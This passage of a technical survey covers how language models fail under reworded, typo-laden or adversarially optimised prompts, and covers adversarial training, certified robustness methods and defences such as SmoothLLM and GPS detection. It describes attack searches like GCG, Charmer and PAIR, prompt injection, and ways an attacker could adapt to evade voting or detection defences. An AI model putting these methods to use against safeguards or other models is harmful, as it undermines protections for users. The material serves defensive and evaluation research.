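In *PromptRobust*, their 2023 study of attacks on instructions, Zhu and colleagues tested nine models on 13 datasets. Because the models started from very different accuracies, they measured the relative loss, or performance drop rate. The formula, as given in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023), is equivalent to

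1 − (score with the attacked prompt) / (score with the original prompt)

How serious a loss looks can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a drop rate, which is the loss divided by the original score. Falls from 80% to 60% and from 40% to 20% are both 20 points, but their drop rates are 25% and 50%. In Brittlebench, Llama 3.1 8B's drop rate from quotation marks is about 50%, and GPT-5's drop rate from word-level changes is about 13%.

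Zhu and colleagues attacked the three best prompts of each type. A top-ranked prompt's lead is often partly due to chance, so almost any change to the prompt may lower its score somewhat. The measured drops can include this effect as well as the attack's.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 paraphrase whole user requests, ten ways each, and corrected the paraphrases by hand. They then measured how often a model's answer beat GPT-4 Turbo's, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Llama 2 70B Chat had an average win rate of 29.18%. Its rate was 9.38% with the worst wording of each request and 54.86% with the best, a gap of 45.48 points.

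Much of this gap comes from comparing the highest and lowest scores among 11 wordings, and it is not a loss of accuracy. The standard deviation between wordings was 15.61 points. In 11 random draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values differ by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, which would be a gap of about 50 points here. Testing more wordings would widen the gap. Some of the variation may also come from the judge or from chance in the answers.

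The worst wording was hard to predict because it differed between models. Even within the Llama family, models shared the same worst wording for only 2% of requests. A wording that lowers one model's performance may therefore not lower another's, which fits the earlier finding that adversarial text often transfers poorly between models.

### Whether scale and reasoning help

Cao and colleagues found that larger models gave better answers but were no more consistent. From Llama 2 7B to 70B, the average win rate rose from 19.52% to 29.18%, and the standard deviation rose from 13.32 to 15.61 points. However, a win rate has less room to vary when it is close to zero. As a share of the average, the standard deviation fell from 68% to 53%, so scale may have improved consistency more than the absolute figures suggest.

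Newer results show more benefit from scale. In the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were generally more consistent. On GSM8K, the most frequent result across wordings differed from the result for the original wording on 17.70% of problems with the smallest model and 4.12% with the largest. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also reports that stronger models did well under surface changes that keep the meaning, though every model got worse under some of the perturbations tested. The benefit was smaller for the word-level changes in Brittlebench, which lowered the score of Qwen 3 4B by 9.27 points and that of Qwen 3 32B by 7.54.

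The evidence on reasoning is less consistent. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on prompts with typos, missing function words and extra spaces.

| | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning reduced the drop by only 0.41 points. The number of errors rose by about a third with or without reasoning, so the drop was smaller mostly because the model made fewer errors to begin with when it reasoned. Another model rated the reasoning slightly lower on the altered questions.

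These drops are smaller than the 4.28 to 6.49 points that Claude lost under the same three changes in the main results. The reasoning test left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer, which may explain part of the difference. It also pooled all the questions, so tests with more questions counted for more.

Faghih and colleagues found a clearer benefit from long reasoning in Qwen 3, where it improved both accuracy and consistency under paraphrase. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that typos hurt GPT-5.4, a newer model, more with high reasoning effort than without reasoning. They changed one character in each of 10% of the words and averaged the results over four tests. When the typos imitated hitting a neighbouring key, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points with high reasoning effort and 9.3 without reasoning. When the typos swapped neighbouring letters, it lost 8.7 points with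 high reasoning effort and 5.0 without. The samples contained only 100 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Some swaps in that study turned one number in a maths problem into another, so some of the losses on those problems are not real errors. In four open models, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that 77% of right answers became wrong when a swap changed a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Such swaps affect the results with and without reasoning, so they don't by themselves explain why GPT-5.4 lost more when it reasoned.

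### Random and optimised rewordings

The mild losses from paraphrase in Brittlebench are hard to compare with the results of a search such as SECA, which made GPT-4o mini fail on 18% of questions in a single try. Brittlebench measures the net change in accuracy, so questions that the model gets right only after a paraphrase offset those it gets wrong only after one. SECA starts from questions that the model gets right and keeps the most damaging of up to 270 rewordings, some of which may have changed the meaning.

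The same contrast appears with typos. Random typos in about half of the words lowered the scores of the models in Brittlebench by 4 to 10 points, while the Charmer attack, which chooses its edits, misled Llama 2 on 95% of film reviews with fewer than three character edits on average. The models and tasks differ, but the results suggest that the choice of edits can matter far more than their number.

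Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing ordinary and optimised paraphrases directly in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to write paraphrases that make a second copy of the same model answer factual questions incorrectly. A language model checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, counting only questions that it first answered correctly. An answer counts as a failure only if it is wrong and the paraphrase passed the check.

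| Paraphrases | Passed the check | Failures with one paraphrase | Failures with at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the untrained model | 64.68% | 34.01% | 73.68% |
| After training for meaning and variety | 80.37% | 39.27% | 75.71% |
| After further training to cause errors | 87.46% | 55.06% | 87.04% |

Much of the rise from 34% to 55% comes from writing more valid paraphrases. Dividing the failures by the share of paraphrases that were valid gives failure rates of roughly 53%, 49% and 63% per valid paraphrase. By the same calculation, training the paraphrasing model to cause errors raised the failure rate by only 4 to 5 points for two Qwen models. Trying five paraphrases instead of one had a much larger effect than the training, even when the untrained model wrote them.

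Stronger models usually failed less often. With the fully trained paraphraser, GPT-5 failed on 6.20% of the TruthfulQA questions with one paraphrase and 14.57% with the worst of five. If failures were equally likely on every question and independent, the second figure would be about 27%, so failures seem concentrated in certain questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed on 41.85% with one paraphrase, almost the same as the 41.69% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before it answers.

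This comparison has two weaknesses. The paraphraser learned from a small model's errors and didn't adapt to the model under test, so a search run directly against that model might lower its performance more. The check on meaning was also used in training, so the paraphraser may have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes.

The evidence lacks a test that compares random and optimised rewordings on the same current model and the same questions. Both kinds would need the same number of candidates, the same number of tries per candidate, and a final check on meaning by people or by a model not used in the search. SECA, for example, compares its rewordings with the original questions but not with the worst of 270 ordinary rewordings. If those caused as many errors, the search would have no benefit beyond the number of attempts. The study that reworded abstracts for an AI reviewer included such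 a control, but it measured review scores, not errors.

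## Training for robustness and proving it

The failures that a search finds can also serve as training data. Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on the texts in its training set. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst text that a search can find near each of them:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the training set. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the text x′ with the highest loss. The outer step keeps x′ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. Suppose a review has three permitted versions with losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. Training on versions picked at random would use two thirds of its steps on the two that the model already handles, while adversarial training trains on the third. Once the weights have changed, a different version may have the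 highest loss, so the search has to run again.

The formula assumes the inner step finds the true maximum. A real search often misses it, and the model then learns to resist only the kind of text the search produces. For instance, BERT trained on Charmer's character edits remained just as vulnerable to TextFooler's word replacements.

### Searching in text or in embeddings

The inner search has to run for every training example, which makes text searches very expensive. The typical GCG run described earlier takes about as much computation as 129,500 forward passes, counting a backward pass as two forward ones. The cheaper option is to move the embeddings e directly by a vector δ of limited length:

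min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(e + δ), y) ]

Projected gradient descent can solve this inner problem approximately in a few steps. Ten steps use about as much compute as 30 forward passes, or less than 1/4,000 of the compute used by the GCG run.

Searching over embeddings also covers different inputs from searching over text. A small region around the original embeddings contains countless points that match no text, and it may not contain the embedding of any other token. It also excludes insertions and changes of word order, because these move many embeddings a long way. Training on perturbed embeddings therefore helps against text attacks only if what the model learns carries over to text.

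*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work on teaching models to refuse harmful requests, in which using embedding attacks reduced the computation needed for training by orders of magnitude and considerably improved robustness to text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the loss in this kind of training has a second part that rewards normal answers to ordinary requests, because a model could otherwise lower its loss by refusing everything. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise called MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks with a similar running time.

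*SecPO* (2026) reports a less favourable result for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data that a model processes. The experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B ten adjustable embeddings per example, which started as common words such as "the" and "and". Across six set-ups, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after training, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. The two findings are compatible, since training on embedding attacks can be much better than no adversarial training and still no better than training on ordinary text examples. *SecPO* therefore uses text attacks for its main method. After 30 training steps, a search against the model rarely found an injection that worked, although a stronger search might still have found one.

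### Training for consistency under rewording

Most of this work concerns attackers, but two studies address the ordinary rewordings discussed in the previous section. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) used the 100 requests of Cao and colleagues, each with ten paraphrases, and compared the vectors that Llama 2 13B computes for them halfway through its layers. The paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be further from the original than other paraphrases were from each other, though the correlation between this distance and the loss of quality was only 0.36.

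LAP adds a vector δ to the model's internal vectors as a stand-in for a paraphrase. The inner loop makes δ as long as possible while keeping the loss on the reference answer within a small margin of its original value. The outer loop then trains the model with δ added. LAP raised the win rate on the worst wording of each request by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

The inner step in the formula above is meant to find a change that does a lot of harm. The limit on the loss is supposed to preserve the meaning, but it also prevents the inner loop from finding such a change. This may be one reason the gains are small. With only 100 requests, an improvement of half a point could easily be due to chance.

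Sadrieh trains on several human-written wordings of each task, without any search. The thesis reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients lost about a fifth of their length. One remedy, Prompt-TIES, sets the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient to zero, picks the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. If three wordings give a weight the entries 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the ordinary average is 0.2 and Prompt-TIES uses 0.4.

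This roughly halved the variance between wordings of the same question for two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 0.6B, on 11 tasks that were not part of the training. Accuracy fell somewhat for Llama and rose for Qwen. Two models with 8 billion weights showed no such benefit. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. However, only the two large models were trained with LoRA, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size.

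The measure of variance also leaves out questions that a model gets wrong in every wording, so a question drops out if training makes the model consistently wrong on it. This happened with one of six examples that Sadrieh examined by hand. Qwen's higher accuracy makes it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. Sadrieh didn't run an adversarial search on the trained models, so their worst-case performance is unknown.

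### What a certificate promises

A defence that withstands known attacks may fail against new ones. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recall in *RS-Del* that attackers broke six of the nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference months before it took place, and thirteen other defences soon afterwards. A certificate is meant to end this cycle by guaranteeing that f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ within distance r of x, whatever search an attacker uses. The certified radius is the largest r for which the method can prove this.

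A model may still be robust at a text even if the method finds no proof. Verified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is therefore a lower bound on the true accuracy under the worst permitted change, while accuracy after an attack is an upper bound.

### Interval bounds

One way to prove robustness is to enclose all permitted inputs in a box and compute which outputs the box can lead to. Suppose one position in a review may contain "film", "movie" or "flick", with the embeddings (2, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3). In the smallest box around all three, the first number, a, ranges from 2 to 3 and the second, b, from 1 to 3. Suppose also that the score margin (the right class's score minus the best wrong score) is 2a − b. Its lowest value in the box is 2·2 − 3 = 1, which is positive, so the model is right for all three words.

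The same rule works for every layer that computes weighted sums. The lowest output comes from using the lower end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The highest output comes from using the opposite ends, and these bounds form the box for the next layer.

Boxes contain points that match no permitted word, so a proof can fail even when the model is right for every permitted word. If the margin were 2a − b − 2, it would be 1, 2 and 1 for the three words, so the model would still be right. But the lower bound would be −1, from the corner (2, 3), where there is no word, and the proof would fail. In a deep network, the extra space in the boxes usually grows from layer to layer.

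Interval bounds suit short, fixed lists of synonyms. If any character may replace any other, the box at each position has to enclose the whole alphabet, and together the boxes cover every text of that length. The method can't handle insertions and deletions because it assumes a fixed number of positions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted an earlier workaround that runs the model's first layers on every edited text and draws the box around the results. This takes about as long as running the whole model on every edited text, which would give the exact answer.

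### Lipschitz bounds

LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2025, avoids boxes by asking how much a single edit can change the score margin. Let g_j(x) be the right class's score minus the score of a wrong class j. Suppose G_j is a number such that

|g_j(x) − g_j(x′)| ≤ G_j · d(x, x′)

for all texts x and x′, where d is the edit distance in characters. G_j is called a Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is then

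r = min_j ⌊g_j(x) / G_j⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, a classifier gives a news story scores of 3.1 for world news, 1.2 for business and 0.5 for sport, and one edit can change any margin by at most 0.8. The margin over business is 1.9, and 1.9/0.8 rounds down to 2. The margin over sport is 2.6, which gives 3. The radius is the smaller number, 2. After two edits, world news must still lead business by at least 0.3, but after three it could be 0.5 behind.

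LipsLev finds G_j by multiplying the largest effects of the individual layers. If one edit can change the sequence of character embeddings by at most 2, the next layer multiplies a change by at most 0.8, and the last by at most 0.5, then G_j is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. This bound is valid but usually too high, because no single edit has to produce the largest effect in every layer.

With ordinary training, the constants are far too large to prove anything. Classifiers of film review sentences were 86% to 89% accurate, but their constants were between 129 and 2,850, and their verified accuracy was zero. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps the overall constant at or below 1. This lowered accuracy to between 63% and 67%, compared with about 56% for always giving the same answer.

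The results were better on the news stories of AG News. The table shows the most accurate of three versions of the classifier.

| Accuracy on AG News | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 74.80% | 74.80% |
| After an attack with Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Every edit tested | 62.07% | too slow |
| Proved with interval bounds | 29.10% | not possible |
| Proved with LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |

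At distance 1, the model is actually robust on 62.07% of the stories, so LipsLev fails to verify more than a third of those. Charmer's result is almost exact, which shows that a good attack can estimate robustness better than a proof, although it guarantees nothing. LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second per story, while testing every edit takes 29 seconds. Interval bounds can verify more texts than LipsLev. On full-length film reviews at distance 1, they verified up to 61.5%, compared with at most 31.4% for LipsLev.

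The guarantee comes with a loss of accuracy. BERT classifies about 95% of these stories correctly, 20 points more than the classifier in the table, which has a single convolutional layer and reads one character at a time. The theorem covers only convolutional networks. Transformers pose two problems: the tokenizer can turn one character edit into several token edits, and the effect of an input change on the attention layers has no upper limit. Transformers that read single characters avoid the first problem but do poorly on some classification tasks.

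### Voting over shortened copies

Randomised deletion makes many copies of a text, deletes each element of each copy with probability p, runs an ordinary classifier on what remains, and returns the most common answer. Two similar texts produce many of the same shortened copies, so their votes can't differ much. The method doesn't require knowledge of the network's layers.

To see how much they can differ, suppose an attacker replaces r elements of x to produce x′. Let μ be the share of copies of x that the model answers correctly.

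1. The deletions remove all r of the replaced elements in a share p^r of the copies. The other copies make up 1 − p^r of the total.
2. Even if all of those other copies get the right answer, copies without any of the r elements and with the right answer must make up at least μ − (1 − p^r) of the total.
3. These copies contain only elements that x and x′ have in common. Deletion produces them from x′ with the same probabilities, and the classifier gives them the same answers.
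4. The right answer's share of the vote for x′ is therefore at least μ − 1 + p^r, even if every other copy of x′ gets a wrong answer.

With two classes, the right answer wins if it has at least half of the vote, ignoring exact ties. The condition is

μ − 1 + p^r ≥ 1/2

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, six replacements leave 0.99 − 1 + 0.531 = 0.521, which is enough, but seven leave only 0.468, so the radius is 6. The same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements, because replacements are the worst case. If the attacker could only delete elements, the radius would be 37, because the shortened text's copies would be a subset of the original's, and the 1% of wrong votes could form a majority only in a subset smaller than 2% of the total.

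Large radii require high deletion rates. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1 at p = 0.5, 3 at p = 0.8 and 6 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, the classifier has to classify the text from a tenth of it, so researchers train it on shortened texts.

Huang and colleagues developed the method for detecting malicious software, where the elements are the bytes of a program file. When they deleted 99.5% of the bytes, accuracy on one dataset fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median radius was 137 bytes, one less than the maximum at that rate. Testing every file within 128 bytes of the original would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs, while the vote takes a few thousand.

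*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to more than two classes and applied it to text. The condition becomes p^r ≥ (2 + μ₂ − μ)/2, where μ₂ is the runner-up's vote share. With shares of 0.90 and 0.05 and p = 0.9, the radius is 5, compared with 4 under the two-class condition. The unit is a word, meaning any string between two spaces, and the classifier is the transformer RoBERTa.

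| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 words |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 words |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 words |

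The median radius is 6 for spam and 2 for film reviews, though the texts are about equally long and the deletion rate is the same. A tenth of a spam message usually still looks like spam, while a reviewer's opinion may depend on a few words that the deletions remove.

A change to one character affects at most two words, so a radius of two words covers every single-character edit. At least half of the AG News stories have a radius at least that large. LipsLev proved robustness to single-character edits for 38.80% of the stories, using a model almost 20 points less accurate.

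The guarantee from voting can be wrong, however, because nobody can run the classifier on all possible copies. CERT-ED uses 1,000 random copies to choose the answer and 4,000 more to estimate the vote shares at a 95% confidence level, so the stated radius for any given text has up to a 5% chance of being too large. LipsLev's bounds avoid this error because they don't involve sampling.

In the later paper *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) certify a larger radius by using higher deletion rates for longer texts, which can lose more words before the classifier fails. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That would correspond to four or five more words of radius, since each additional word adds six or seven orders of magnitude in CERT-ED's results. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes replacing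 certificates such as CERT-ED's with guarantees that take less computation but hold on average over many inputs instead of for each one.

### Defences without a proof

Voting can help even without a useful guarantee. SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) as a defence against attacks on refusals, randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. The idea is that a string of tokens found by a search such as GCG stops working when a few characters change, while an ordinary request still works with some typos. Robey tests versions with as few as two copies and 10% of the characters changed.

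At that rate, about 40% of five-letter words get a typo. Brittlebench's results suggest that this many typos would lower current models' accuracy on each copy by several points, though the vote may recover some of the loss. The defence should also be weaker against whole-sentence rewordings, because they remain readable after the same typos.

In one of Robey's comparisons, GCG and PAIR, another search method, generate their attacks before SmoothLLM is applied, so the results don't show what happens when the attacker knows about the vote. That attacker could average the loss over many randomly altered copies and look for a prompt that works on most of them. The RS-Del paper reports a test of this kind, using gradient attacks adapted to the method's random deletions. The RS-Del model had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks tested, including some that made far more edits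 than the certificate covers.

Another approach is to detect altered texts and reject them. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) is based on the idea that adversarial texts are unstable, so masking one word moves the model's internal vector for the text further than usual. GPS ranks the words by gradient size, masks each of the top 20 in turn, and measures the change in the vector as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The average change was 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for others. A small network then uses the pattern of changes to classify the text.

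GPS's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%, averaging about 88%, on test sets in which half of the texts were adversarial. Adversarial texts make up a smaller share of real traffic. If one text in a hundred were adversarial and the detector were 88% accurate on both kinds of text, only about 7% of the texts it flagged would be adversarial.

The detector's performance also depends on the attacks used to train it. When trained on DeepWordBug's typos, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.943 on typos but 0.649 on BERT-Attack's word replacements. Flagging every text in a balanced test would score higher, at 0.667. Training on word replacements carried over much better to typos, where a detector trained on TextFooler scored 0.915.

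Tuck and Verma tested three existing attacks, none of which was designed to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew about GPS could discard every candidate that reacts too strongly to masking, just as current searches discard candidates with a low similarity score. The reported accuracy therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

### Paraphrases and generated text

A certificate over edits does not cover texts outside its radius, and most paraphrases are outside. The rewordings that people wrote for Ribeiro and colleagues were 43 character edits from the originals on average, while LipsLev rarely certifies robustness to more than one or two.

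A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also include texts with different answers, as described in the section on edit distance. A model that correctly answers both "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p" can't have a radius of even one word at either question. Long texts allow a larger radius, since a spam message may well remain spam after any six words change, but rewording one of its sentences can take more than six edits.

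Certifying a model against paraphrase would require an exact definition of the permitted texts and a way to bound the model's behaviour on all of them. Sampling gives a weaker result. If a model correctly answers every paraphrase in a random sample from one generator, the bound given earlier for failed searches limits how often the model fails on that generator's paraphrases, but it does not rule out rare failures, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

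*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why generated text is harder to certify than a single classification. If each token of an answer is certified as a separate classification, each certificate holds only if the earlier tokens stay the same, and a single changed token alters the probabilities of all the later ones. A dose such as "2.2g" may consist of four tokens, so no single certificate protects it. Requiring every token to stay the same would be too strict, because it would count a harmless change of wording as a failure.

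The paper instead certifies that an attacker can't cause a particular harmful output, which may be a token, a phrase or part of a longer conversation. Its guarantees cover only attacks that tamper with the training data, not edits to a prompt.

A model that generates text can still be certified against prompt edits if its task is to choose among a few labels. *CluCERT* (2025) does this by voting over altered copies of the input. Its guarantee covers only word replacements, so it no longer applies if even one word is inserted.
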